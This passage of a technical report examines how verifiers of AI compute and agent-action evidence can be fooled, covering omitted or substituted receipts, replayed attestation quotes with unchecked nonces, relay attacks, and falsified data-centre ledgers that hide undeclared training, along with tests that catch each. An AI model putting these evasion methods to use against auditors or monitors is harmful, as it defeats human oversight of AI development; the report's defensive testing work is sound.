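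A tester can build three more cases from this packet. The first removes a receipt from the middle and recomputes the chain around the gap, so a verifier that checks only the chain will miss the omission. The second replaces the missing receipt with a copy of receipt 29 under a new receipt identifier. The packet then has 30 receipts for 30 jobs, but one job number appears twice and another not at all, so a verifier that only counts receipts will accept it. The third is a benign control that contains all 30 receipts in a different order.

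The hardest omission to detect is one where the developer also changes the manifest. The developer deletes job 30 from the list, signs the shorter list and submits the 29 matching receipts. The receipts match the manifest, so a verifier that has only this packet can't tell that anything is wrong. If the developer had to file the hash of the original manifest with a regulator before the first job, the verifier can reject the shorter list. A challenge set should include this case with and without the filed hash, and record the version without it as a fault that the verifier can't detect.

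ClaimReceipt had an easier task than a compute verifier would, since Zhu and Chang knew all 30 assignments before they started. A developer rarely knows in advance how many jobs a training run will take, because chips fail and engineers change their plans. The developer would therefore have to add a signed entry to the manifest before each new job starts.

### Rejection, inconclusive or dispute

Zhu and Chang gave their specification to an outside language model to see whether another reader would predict the same verdicts for the 11 faults. The first attempt produced no usable answer because the model ran out of space. A second attempt, which departed from the planned procedure, produced ten readable answers, but only three matched the verifier's verdicts. The most common cause of the mismatches was that the specification didn't state whether each fault occurred before or after the prover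 had committed to the records.

That timing also helps to explain why other systems treat missing evidence more harshly. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) describes a verifier for investigating incidents between AI agents from different organisations. It works on a finished bundle of records and the links between them, such as the link from a request to the endpoint that received it. A signed receipt covers the whole bundle. The verifier checks the signature and hashes, then rejects the bundle if the list of links is absent or a link points to a missing record. If the bundle is well formed but lacks the evidence needed to answer a particular question, the verifier returns "inconclusive".

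Alshammari and colleagues' manifest is, in effect, an inventory signed after the events. If an item it lists is missing, that item did exist, and somebody has lost, damaged or withheld it. For the same reason, ReplayAudit rejects a training run when the prover can't produce a record it has already sealed. A manifest signed before the work is only a plan, and a missing receipt doesn't show that the developer is hiding one, because Job 30 may have crashed or never started. A compute verifier should therefore reject a packet that lacks a sealed record, and return "inconclusive" for a planned job with no receipt.

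Alshammari and colleagues tested their verifier on 240 recorded interactions, half of them with a planted irregularity. It found all 120 irregularities and raised no alarm on the other 120 interactions. When they stopped it from using the links, it returned "inconclusive" for all 240, although every signature was valid. This result was certain because their rules require links for every question. They did not systematically test altered bundles, so the rejection rules still need negative cases. For compute packets, two cases would be enough to test whether the verifier distinguishes a packet changed after signing from one that is validly signed but incomplete. In the first, the tester deletes a power log and leaves the old signature, and the verifier should reject the packet. In the second, the tester deletes the log and every reference to it, then signs the packet again, and the verifier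 should return "inconclusive" for any claim that needs the log.

Honest provers can also lose records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a log silently lost 9.66 per cent of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. Zhao discusses a hypothetical company whose log disappears when it moves its files to new storage. An auditor would be wrong to treat the gap as proof of a violation, because the missing approval may have existed. Zhao recommends an undecidable verdict on the claim and a separate finding of poor record-keeping. The second finding matters because a prover who faces no consequences for an undecidable verdict can discard any receipt that would refute its claim. A regulator could also set a deadline for producing the record and treat continued silence as a breach of the reporting rules, without assuming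 what the record contained.

A third outcome, dispute, makes sense when two parties share responsibility for a receipt. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a peer-to-peer network in which owners of idle graphics processors run AI models for strangers. Before a gateway assigns a job to a worker, it signs an envelope that states the model's hash, the price, the deadline and a cap on usage. The customer and the worker each keep a copy. The worker returns the output with a signed proof of completion, and then the worker and the gateway both sign the receipt. Every job that a worker accepts must end in a receipt or an abort record, which includes a rule for refunds.

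If the gateway refuses to sign, the worker can open a dispute and use the envelope and the completion proof as evidence. A verifier that blamed the worker for the missing receipt would let the gateway avoid paying for finished work. If it instead assumed that the worker had done the job, the worker could be paid for a job that can't be audited. The network audits a small random sample of jobs, about one every three days for each worker under Lin and Zhang's example settings. It uses the hash of the receipt to select them, so a job with no receipt can't be selected. Lin and Zhang therefore send such a job to the abort or dispute process instead of counting it as paid work that wasn't sampled.

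A challenge set for these rules needs at least three cases:

| Evidence for the job | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Envelope, completion proof and a receipt that only the worker has signed | dispute |
| Envelope and abort record | closed under the refund rule |
| Envelope alone, after the deadline | abort or dispute process, never payment |

The design has had little testing. Lin and Zhang describe a live network, BeeNet, in which both sides sign receipts, but they rely on its operator's documentation and could not verify how it works inside. The dispute rule also depends on the gateway and worker having opposing interests. The worker wants to be paid, so it has a reason to preserve the evidence. But when a developer trains a model in its own data centre, it is both gateway and worker, and if it wants to hide a job, it won't report the missing receipt.

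### Who keeps the list

In ClaimReceipt's 30-assignment run, one operator held the separate keys for signing the manifest, issuing tickets and opening the private evidence. That operator could have left an assignment off the manifest or issued no ticket for it. The outside timestamp shows that the manifest existed before the first ticket, but it can't show that the operator prepared only one manifest. An operator could timestamp a long manifest and a short one, then submit whichever suited the results. A compute regulator would need to receive the manifest itself and allow only one for each run.

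A second record kept by someone else makes this much harder. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the language model, and comparing it with the harness's logs exposed all 28 of the false logs that had passed the harness's own hash chain. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text raised no alarm on 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, and the gaps were real, because one widely used harness had failed to record some of the model's replies. A tester who had used those 15 logs as benign controls without comparing them with the ledger would have assigned them the wrong expected verdict.

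The ledger worked because the harness had no other way to reach the model. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which every service that an AI agent uses signs its own receipt and publishes it encrypted, so the agent's operator can't forge or edit it. A cloud company that rents out chips could likewise sign receipts for its customers' jobs. A developer who omitted a job would then have to persuade the cloud company to omit it too. Figuera acknowledges that an agent that never calls a participating service leaves no receipt. A developer that owns its chips also has no cloud company to sign receipts for its jobs.

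With every pass, Zhu and Chang warn that the verifier has confirmed completeness only for work that entered the system. A job that never received a ticket leaves no gap in the list, so finding it would require evidence about the chips, including any that the developer never declared.

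## Genuine evidence from the wrong event: evidence bundles and attestation reports

A packet can contain every required kind of document and still fail to support its claim, because one of the documents belongs to something else. Suppose a developer runs undeclared software during job 40 and puts the attestation report from job 12 into job 40's packet. The hardware signed the report, nobody has altered it, and its certificates lead back to the manufacturer, but it describes a different job. This is a substitution fault, in which every document is authentic and correctly signed but at least one comes from another job, time, machine or policy.

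The defence is binding. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025), an analysis of a login protocol, explains that binding makes a document harder to move into another context. For example, the receipt for job 40 might contain the hash of that job's attestation report, as an AIR receipt does. The verifier then has to hash the report in the packet and compare the two values. If the programmer forgets that comparison, every signature check still passes and the verifier accepts the report from job 12.

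### Moving a document instead of damaging it

If a tester flips any byte in job 40's report, the signature check fails whether or not the verifier compares the hashes, so the test can't reveal a missing comparison. The tester also can't edit the report and sign it again, because the signing key is locked inside the hardware.

A substitution test takes two valid packets, a donor and a recipient, and moves one document from the donor to the recipient. The tester needs no signing key because the document is unchanged. With 100 jobs, there are 9,900 ways to put one job's report into another job's packet.

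The choice of donor, the event that supplies the swapped evidence, matters more than the number of swaps. The most useful donor matches the recipient in every respect but one. A donor from a different cluster, month and model would cause input masking, because a check on any one of the three would reject it and the test wouldn't show whether the other two checks work.

### Seventeen altered or incomplete bundles

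Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, tested a verifier with damaged evidence and later with genuine evidence in the wrong place. They are two of the three researchers behind A2A-ForensicTrace, and this paper also covers messages between AI agents at different organisations rather than compute. In their synthetic example, a family doctor's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, the laboratory's agent returns the result, and a claim goes to the insurer.

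Each message has its own evidence bundle, which a reviewer can check later without contacting any of the organisations. The verifier always checks the bundle's format, the hash of the message, the sender's signature and the proof that the message is in a log. It also checks the log's signed checkpoint, which states the log's Merkle root and size at one moment. Four more checks depend on the policy:

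- Witness: a second key has also signed the checkpoint.
- Continuity: the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint.
- Capability: signed grants authorise the sender to act for somebody else.
- Context: the checkpoint appears in a separate journal of checkpoints.

The full profile requires all four, and each of the other four profiles leaves out one. An insurance claim also needs the bundle for the scan result it relies on, which the verifier checks under every profile.

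The original test suite had 17 negative cases, each made from a valid bundle by a single change:

| What the testers changed | Cases | Check that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Altered the message or the sender's signature | 2 | Message hash; sender's signature |
| Altered the proof that the message is in the log | 2 | Log inclusion |
| Altered the current or previous checkpoint | 2 | Signed checkpoint |
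| Altered the proof that the log has only grown | 2 | Continuity |
| Altered the witness's signature | 1 | Witness |
| Altered the scope of a grant, or tied the grant to another message | 2 | Capability |
| Altered unsigned labels on the scan result (action, case or examination) | 3 | Match between claim and result |
| Removed the scan result, the witness evidence or the journal | 3 | Presence of the required evidence |

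The verifier rejected all 17 cases under the full profile, but the suite contained hardly any substitution. The closest case tied a grant to another message. In the three label cases, the testers mislabelled the right scan result, and no case supplied a different genuine result.

An "accept" verdict means only that the bundle passed the checks in the chosen profile. A bundle that passes the full profile also passes the other four, but one that passes another profile may fail the full one. If the profile omits the capability check, an accepted bundle may come from a sender with no authority. Genuine evidence can therefore be checked under the wrong rules. In the prototype, each optional check is off unless the reviewer turns it on. The journal can record the settings in force when the system issued the bundle, but the verifier doesn't compare them with its own. Alshammari and Bahsi leave the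 choice of profile to a trusted reviewer. A compute verifier should at least state the policy and its version in each verdict, so that a regulator can refuse a verdict reached under the wrong policy or version.

### The right file name and the wrong result

In a separate study, Alshammari and Bahsi swapped in unchanged evidence from other valid bundles. They used five kinds of swap: a scan result from another case, a result from another examination in the same case, a grant for another message, a witness signature on another checkpoint, and the log proof and checkpoint of another message. They tested ten examples of each kind under five profiles, for a total of 250 tests.

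The verifier rejected 240 of the 250 test cases. The ten it accepted were all swapped grants under the profile that omits the capability check, as the researchers had predicted. The swapped log proofs failed the message hash check first, so those tests don't show whether the verifier would detect a transplanted log proof without that check.

Alshammari and Bahsi then tried a closer match. They took a claim that relied on scan result A and, without changing the claim, put result B where the verifier would look for A. B was also genuine and concerned the same case and examination as A. The verifier accepted the claim in all 50 tests. B was later than A in those tests, so the researchers repeated them with a result earlier than A, and the verifier accepted all 50 again.

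The verifier had used A's identifier to find a file, then checked that the file held a valid scan result for the right case and examination, but not that the result was A. The software that issued the claims required the exact result in its own records, but a reviewer years later has only the verifier. If a laboratory issued a result and then corrected it, a claim based on the corrected version could pass verification with the old version attached.

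The corrected format adds a signed reference to the claim. It contains the hash of the result message, the sender's key, the message's position in the log and the identity of the checkpoint. The position matters because the same message can appear in the log twice, and both entries would have the same hash. The file's identifier is now used only to find the file.

For the retest, Alshammari and Bahsi fixed the expected verdicts in advance and ran the same evidence through the verifier with and without the correction:

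| Evidence supplied for a claim that relies on result A | Tests per version | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 350 | accept | accept |
| Earlier result, same case and examination | 50 | accept | reject |
| Later result, same case and examination | 50 | accept | reject |
| Same message, another position in the log | 50 | accept | reject |
| Wrong result with altered unsigned labels | 50 | accept | reject |
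| Result A under another identifier | 50 | accept | accept |
| Result A, but a claim in the old format with no reference | 50 | accept | reject |

The test with another identifier is a good benign control because it would expose a corrected verifier that only compares file names. The verifier rejected old claims by design, since it can't supply a reference that nobody signed. Alshammari and Bahsi also repeated ten older kinds of fault to check that the correction hadn't broken anything else. The verifier rejected 460 of those 500 tests and accepted 40 in which the profile didn't require the missing evidence, all as expected.

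These totals make the evidence look broader than it is. Each group of 50 consists of ten synthetic situations under five profiles, and the reference check doesn't depend on the profile. The reference shows only which result the claim's signer chose, and the signer could still choose an outdated one.

The compute equivalent could arise whenever a job runs twice. The earlier job that crashed and ran again has a genuine receipt for each attempt, one for 30,000 chip-hours and the other for 40,000, and both have the same run and job numbers. If the packet's summary refers to both attempts but the verifier looks up receipts by job number, a prover could supply the 30,000 chip-hour receipt twice and hide 10,000 chip-hours. The summary should refer to each receipt by its hash.

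In a later study, Alshammari and Bahsi found a different kind of fault by giving the verifier 400 malformed or incomplete inputs. It rejected 120 properly, but on the other 280 it stopped with an unhandled error instead of returning a verdict. After a repair, it rejected all 400 and still accepted the 70 controls.

### An old report in a new session

Evidence can also come from the right machine at the wrong time. AIR addresses this with a nonce, but that works only if the verifier compares the nonce it receives with the one it sent. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found a verifier that sent nonces but never checked them for one family of hardware.

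Project Veraison is an open-source verifier built on the RATS architecture. Sokolov used it to appraise records of AI agents' actions, with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and keeps a running record of what the machine has loaded. The chip stores this record in registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

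Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every measurement and their order. On request, the chip signs a report called a quote, which contains a hash of the register values and a field for the verifier's nonce.

Sokolov added the hash of an agent's recorded outcome to one register, told Veraison what register values to expect, and submitted three quotes:

| Quote | Signature | Registers | Overall status | Score |
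|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | valid | as expected | affirming | 2 |
| Different outcome recorded | valid | different | contraindicated | 33 |
| One byte flipped in the signed data | invalid | not relevant | contraindicated | 99 |

"Contraindicated" is the strongest refusal in the draft vocabulary that Veraison uses. The scores work rather like reason codes, since they distinguish a wrong register value from a bad signature. They don't quite match the overall status, because 33 falls in the warning range. Sokolov left that question to the maintainers.

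The experiment used a software-emulated TPM, so it tested the verifier's logic and not the security of a chip. Sokolov also had to load the expected register value for that particular record beforehand, which no regulator could do for receipts that don't exist yet. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), a related Internet-Draft, describes a practical alternative in which the verifier stores the approved value from before the record, applies the formula to the record's hash, and compares the result with the signed quote.

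None of the three quotes was old. Sokolov noticed the gap because an earlier, simpler verifier could also return "expired", and Veraison's TPM scheme had no equivalent. Veraison creates a new nonce for each session and the TPM signs it into the quote, but the source code showed that the scheme checked only the signature and the registers. Veraison also copied the session's nonce into its signed result, which made it look as if the nonce had been checked. A prover could therefore submit an old quote, taken when the machine was in good order, as evidence of its current state, as long as the key and the expected values hadn't changed.

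Sokolov also read the code for Veraison's other schemes and found that a second TPM scheme had the same omission, while three schemes for other kinds of hardware did compare the nonces. The fix is to pass the nonce from the quote to the verifier's policy rules and add a rule that rejects a mismatch. With both changes installed, a copy of Veraison rated a byte-identical quote "affirming" in its own session and "contraindicated" in a new one.

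Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. A contributor proposed a change on 10 July, and a maintainer approved it. The change passes the nonce to the policy rules and adds tests for replay, but doesn't include the rule that compares the two nonces. An operator who wants Veraison to refuse an old quote would still have to supply that rule.

The rule also needs a benign control, because the two nonces reach it in slightly different text encodings. One uses "+" and "/" where the other uses "-" and "_". A 32-byte nonce contains at least one of these characters about 74 per cent of the time, so code that compared the raw text would reject roughly three in four valid, fresh quotes. A tester who tried only one such quote would miss the mistake about a quarter of the time.

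### The same faults in a compute packet

In an audit of past training, an auditor shouldn't reject a March receipt just because it is June. The receipt has to belong to the run and the period in the claim. A nonce is useful when the verifier asks a machine about its present state, but it shows only that the machine signed the report after receiving the nonce, so a meter reading in the report could be older than the nonce.

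A correct nonce doesn't identify the machine either. A prover could forward the verifier's request to an honest machine in another cluster and return that machine's fresh, valid report as its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a defence against this relay attack. Two protected programs that should be on the same machine each derive a secret key from the hardware. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. If the request was forwarded to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails. A compute verifier also needs to check that the machine belongs to the declared cluster, for instance against a register of chip keys.

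Unless the documents in a packet are bound together, a manifest for one version of a model could accompany the receipts for another. Sokolov's draft cites a new IETF standard that requires cryptographic binding for evidence grouped to describe one composite system, either by a signature over the whole group or by shared identifiers such as nonces. If the manifest and receipts both contain the hash of the finished model, the verifier can compare the hashes.

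The verifier must also check that each document was signed with the right key. Suppose the developer's job scheduler signs a usage receipt that a chip should have signed. The signature and the scheduler's certificate are valid, but the scheduler has no meter. To catch this, the verifier needs a list of which keys may sign which documents, and it can't simply trust a list from the prover. Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype reads most public keys from a registry inside the bundle and relies on the reviewer to compare that registry with an approved copy. For a later kind of receipt, signed by the organisation that receives a message, they supplied the approved keys and the expected policy from outside the bundle. They ran 700 tests in which the receipt had a valid signature but the wrong context or status, such as a different message, receiver or policy. The verifier rejected all 700 for the intended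 reason.

The expected verdict may differ between layers, as it can between AIR's two levels of assurance. In one of the test vectors in Sokolov's draft, somebody pairs an action with the wrong authorisation. The hardware check should still pass, and the application should refuse the action. In the same way, an attestation service should approve a genuine report from another cluster, and only the compute verifier, which knows what the developer claimed, should reject it. Each case below comes with a benign control that resembles the fault:

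| Genuine evidence in the wrong place | Binding that the case tests | Benign control |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's receipt in this month's claim | Receipt to the run and reporting period | Last month's receipt in a late claim about last month |
| Old attestation report in a live inspection | Report to the verifier's nonce | Fresh report with the nonce in another accepted encoding |
| Another cluster's attestation report | Report to a machine registered to the declared cluster | Report from a replacement machine registered before the job |
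| Manifest for another version of the model | Manifest and receipts to the hash of the finished model | Correct manifest under a new file name |
| Usage receipt signed with the job scheduler's key | Key to its permitted role | Receipt signed with a chip's new key after a recorded key change |
| "Accept" verdict reached under a weaker policy | Verdict to the policy and version agreed for the claim | Verdict under an older policy that applied at the time of the run |

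## A data centre's compute account

Binding ties each document to the right job, but it can't detect an undeclared job, which has no documents. A verifier can look for undeclared jobs through compute accounting, which means adding up all the work that a data centre declares, checking that the chips really did it, and comparing the total with what they could have done in the same period. If the declared jobs account for only nine tenths of the chips' time, the operator could have used the remaining tenth to train something else.

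### False declarations and undeclared use

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier has to establish both that the declared work follows the rules and that there is no undeclared work. A declaration can fail because it is false or because it accurately describes forbidden work. Undeclared work can run on chips the verifier knows about or on chips hidden from it.

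Replaying training steps can expose a false declaration, and compute accounting can expose undeclared work on known chips. For hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from factory to destruction. A prover needs to evade only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The prover could also split a forbidden run between known and hidden chips so that each part stays below the limit. To prevent this, the limit for each part could be half the overall limit.

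A prover can also declare work it never did to account for hours it spent on something else. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of calculations that the chips never performed. It might also declare inference whose answers it can predict with little compute, without running the model. When the month's hours must add up to a fixed total, overstating one job makes room to hide another, so a challenge set for a whole data centre needs some records that overstate work and some that understate it.

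### Claims about what did not happen

A developer may want to prove that it has not trained any model above a certain size, but no receipt can record this directly. Petrie and colleagues propose that the developer supply receipts for everything its chips did, show that none of the work contributed to training such a model, and show that the operations add up to the data centre's total capacity. A company that uses its chips for physics simulations could prove in the same way that it did no AI work in a given month. The supervising processors in this design could also confirm when a chip was idle or switched off.

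The operator may not have to explain every chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a weaker argument, in which the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Computation done elsewhere can also enter the data centre disguised as ordinary input. If a developer trains part of a model on undeclared chips and loads the result as supposed training data, the receipts can be accurate for the declared chips and still understate the model's total compute. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem, though they expect a solution.

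These are still designs, and Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya leaves resource accounting to research that others have not yet published. Neither work presents a field trial on a whole data centre or a set of faulty accounts for testing a verifier. The account below and its faults are therefore constructed.

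### A ledger of 7.2 million chip-hours

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator divides them among four uses. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour, which limits what each use could have involved:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.0 | 1.44 × 10^25 |
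| Inference | 2.2 | 7.92 × 10^24 |
| Experiments | 0.5 | 1.80 × 10^24 |
| Idle | 0.5 | 1.80 × 10^24, if secretly in use |
| Total | 7.2 | 2.59 × 10^25 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the training share performed 5.76 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It would have crossed the threshold at about 69 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe utilisation of around 50 per cent as common for training, so a run at 69 per cent is unlikely, but the hours alone don't rule it out.

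The chip-hours in the ledger must add up to the data centre's total, because every chip had exactly 720 hours in the month, but the operations can fall short of capacity because no operator keeps every chip at full speed all month. An operator can use this gap to hide a lot of work. If the ledger shows 4.0 million chip-hours for training but the chips actually reached 50 per cent of full speed, the declared training took only 3.2 million, and the operator had another 0.8 million to use in secret.

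Even with sensors on the chips, it is hard to tell how fast they were calculating. Baker and colleagues put utilisation at between less than 1 per cent and around 90 per cent, depending on the work, hardware and software. They offer three ways to balance the account.

One is to assume that the operator worked efficiently, and to credit only the hours that an efficient operator would have needed:

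credited chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

If the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation, the declared training accounts for 3.2 million chip-hours and leaves 0.8 million unexplained. The verifier would catch an operator who hid other work in those hours, but would also accuse an honest one whose software reached only 40 per cent. It could assume a more realistic figure or help the honest operator run its chips more efficiently.

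A verifier could instead estimate the operations from electricity use, by multiplying the power reading by the number of operations per unit of energy and adding up the results over the month. The number of operations per unit of energy varies with the type of calculation, memory traffic, temperature and the chip's age, so one reading may fit several kinds of work. Baker and colleagues show how a prover could exploit this. One server can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover does 200 operations on each server but declares the 100-operation option for both, which hides half the work. This would make a good negative case, which the verifier should reject because swapping the two jobs would have doubled the declared output and an honest operator would have no reason to choose the slower arrangement.

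The remaining method compares each job's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern such a job should produce, much as Kimpson's monitor does with electric current. A prover might be able to compress a job into fewer hours while preserving its pattern, but Baker and colleagues don't know how practical this would be.

### Five faulty ledgers

To turn the ledger into negative cases, a tester makes each change below and signs the packet again, so that every signature is valid:

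| Fault | Declared total (million chip-hours) | Check that should fail | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments left out | 6.70 | Declared hours equal chips multiplied by time | Count of the chips and the dates they were installed |
| Experiments left out, idle time raised to 1.0 million | 7.20 | Idle chips use little power | Power readings for each rack |
| Chips booked twice in the same hour | 7.20 | No chip does two full-time jobs at once | Records signed by each chip, or network records |
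| Training claim of 2 × 10^25 operations | 7.20 | Operations don't exceed hours multiplied by peak speed | Tested peak speed of the chip |
| One rack missing | 7.14 | Every chip in the building is on the list | Inspector's count and delivery records |

The missing experiments leave a gap of 0.5 million chip-hours, so a verifier should reject the claim that the ledger is complete and return a code such as HOURS_UNACCOUNTED. A programmer could introduce this error by accident. The European Commission's guidelines allow a developer to leave exploratory research out of a model's training compute, but that research still occupied the chips and belongs in the ledger.

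A claim that no undeclared run exceeded 10^25 operations that month would still hold despite the same gap, because 0.5 million chip-hours at full speed allow only 1.8 × 10^24. After six months with the same gap, the hidden capacity reaches 1.08 × 10^25 operations, and the verdict on that claim should change to inconclusive. A tester should submit the six ledgers in sequence, because a verifier that starts afresh each month will miss the accumulated total.

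In the next case the operator relabels the experiments as idle time. The total is correct again, so arithmetic on the ledger cannot expose the change. If a chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, the false ledger implies that the chips used 4,440 megawatt-hours in the month, but they used 4,740. Variations in the work could hide that difference of about 7 per cent if the verifier has only one meter for the building. A meter on each rack makes it obvious, because a supposedly idle rack draws seven times as much power as it should. The challenge set should include this ledger both with and without the rack readings. Without them, the verifier should return "inconclusive" for the claim that the chips were idle.

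Cankaya describes another test that could help with idle chips. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then demands random pieces of it at short notice. A machine that can return them in time has no memory left for a model. Filling the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, so the test works as a spot check during the month but can't settle a dispute about an earlier day.

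For the double booking, the operator again leaves out the experiments, but adds 0.5 million chip-hours to inference by listing 1,000 chips that were training during the same 500 hours. The total is still 7.2 million, but the chips that ran the experiments now have no entry for that time, so the ledger breaks two rules. A double booking always comes with either a gap or an excessive total, because a ledger with an entry for every chip-hour and the right total cannot contain an overlap. The tester therefore needs the reason code, or a verifier that reports every failure, to tell whether the overlap check works. A suitable benign control is two inference jobs that each use half of the same chip for an hour, provided that the ledger assigns half a chip-hour to each.

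The training claim of 2 × 10^25 would require the chips to run at 139 per cent of their peak speed, so it should be the easiest fault to catch. But a verifier that looks only for unexplained hours will accept it. Under the formula above, with an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the claim accounts for 11.1 million chip-hours, which is more than the whole data centre had, so no hours appear to be missing. The verifier therefore has to check for too much declared work as well as too little.

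This case also depends on the number format. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the European Commission's guidelines count the two equally. If 10^15 is the 16-bit speed and the developer trained in 8 bits, the ceiling rises to about 2.88 × 10^25 and the claim becomes possible. The test has to specify the format, and the verifier needs the matching peak speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier measure that speed against a known reference chip, since the manufacturer might be colluding with the prover.

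In the missing-rack case, a building has 125 racks of 80 chips, and the operator removes one rack from the chip list, the ledger and the power log. The remaining 9,920 chips have 7,142,400 chip-hours, and every figure agrees. An inspector who only checks that the listed racks exist will never find the missing one, so the inspector has to pick places on the floor and check that each rack there is on the list. The rack might have its own power supply, so Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The benign control is a rack that left for repair on the tenth of the month with a signed removal record.

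### Network records and random challenges

An operator could also record half a million chip-hours of training as inference. All the totals would be correct, and both kinds of work would keep the chips busy. Cankaya expects that totals alone, such as training FLOP or the split between training and inference, won't be enough to prevent covert development, and proposes collecting evidence of individual workloads.

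Network taps would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. For inference, a group could contain a few hundred chips, but for training it might have to include the whole cluster. Each tap would convert the traffic into hashes and send only these to the verifier. The prover would keep the original traffic and a manifest of what each stretch of hashes represents. As with a committed job list, the prover would have to fix its records before it knows which ones the verifier will examine.

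The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover must load the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, where machines trusted by different parties repeat the work and compare their results. Only the verdict leaves this group, so the verifier never sees the prover's model or customer data.

As with replayed training steps, even sparse random checks are likely to catch widespread falsification. If every check on a false record exposes it, 3,000 clean checks let Cankaya say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of the records are false. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

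In the ledger with false idle time, 0.5 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours (6.9 per cent) are false. A verifier that draws chip-hours at random and has good evidence for each one needs 42 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. If it draws only from the idle entries, half of which are false, it needs five draws for the same chance. No number of draws will find the missing rack, because the rack has no entries.

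The unit of sampling also matters. A verifier that samples records with equal probability is as likely to pick a short chatbot reply as an hour of training on thousands of chips, even though 0.1 per cent of the records could account for far more than 0.1 per cent of the computing. To reveal this weakness, a challenge set should include one false record of a large job among many thousands of accurate records of small jobs.

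### Two honest totals for one training run

Backpropagation needs intermediate results from the forward pass, in which the model processes its data. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. *Model operations* include each calculation once, while *hardware operations* also include the repeats.

Suppose recomputation makes the number of hardware operations 1.5 times the number of model operations. The chips in the ledger then performed 5.76 × 10^24 hardware operations, at 40 per cent utilisation, but only 3.84 × 10^24 model operations, at 27 per cent. An operator can honestly report the lower figure, which the European Commission's guidelines allow, even though the meters indicate the higher one. This packet is a benign control, and the verifier should accept it if the training code confirms the recomputation.

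Its negative twin has the same two totals but a training program that never repeats a calculation. The extra 1.92 × 10^24 operations then have no explanation, and the operator may have used them for something else. To tell the two packets apart, the verifier needs the code, or a replayed segment of the run with a count of the operations. The ratio of the two totals also helps. The forward pass takes about a third of the model operations in a typical language model, so repeating all of it once gives a ratio of about 1.33. Repetition can explain a ratio of 1.5 only if the program repeats some calculations more than once, which the operator should be able to show.

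Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on a maximum ratio. A maximum of 1 would remove the ambiguity by banning recomputation, but it would substantially reduce efficiency. The two counts are normally equal for inference, so a tester can create another negative case by applying the ratio of 1.5 to the inference row. This would reveal whether a programmer had allowed for recomputation everywhere.

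### Values on both sides of a tolerance

The 30 per cent margin comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which rely on the provider's best judgement. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose models and mentions no new margin. A test case should name the version of the guidelines it follows. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

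The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, and a programmer could easily take it as a percentage of the measured one. For a report of 3.84 × 10^24, the true number of model operations may lie between 2.69 × 10^24 and 4.99 × 10^24. Four test values cover the upper limit:

| Model operations according to the verifier | Expected result | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 4.98 × 10^24 | within the margin | Limit too strict |
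| 5.00 × 10^24 | outside | Limit too loose |
| 5.60 × 10^24 | outside | No working limit |
| 3.84 × 10^24, with 5.76 × 10^24 hardware operations | within the margin | Comparison with the wrong count |

A verifier that rejects 5.60 × 10^24 but accepts 5.00 × 10^24 has probably used the measured figure, which would put the limit at 5.49 × 10^24. The tester should add similar values around the lower limit, because an operator may also report too much.

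These values assume that the verifier knows the true number exactly. If its measurement can be off by 5 per cent either way, it can't tell whether a reading of 4.98 × 10^24 or 5.00 × 10^24 is inside the margin and should return "inconclusive" for both. The test values would then have to be further apart, for instance 4.70 × 10^24 for acceptance and 5.30 × 10^24 for rejection.

An estimate within the margin can still be on the wrong side of the regulatory threshold. If a developer reports 9.5 × 10^24 and the verifier finds 1.2 × 10^25, the report is accurate within 30 per cent, but the model exceeds 10^25. The verifier should pass the report on accuracy, fail it on the threshold, and give the two results separately. Otherwise a developer could appear to be under the threshold by reporting a figure from the lower end of the permitted range.

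The 30 per cent margin would be far too wide for the ledger of chip-hours. It would allow a gap of 2.16 million chip-hours, more than four times the amount used by the missing experiments. The operator knows how many chips it has and when each job started, so the ledger needs a much smaller tolerance, mainly for rounding and faulty clocks.

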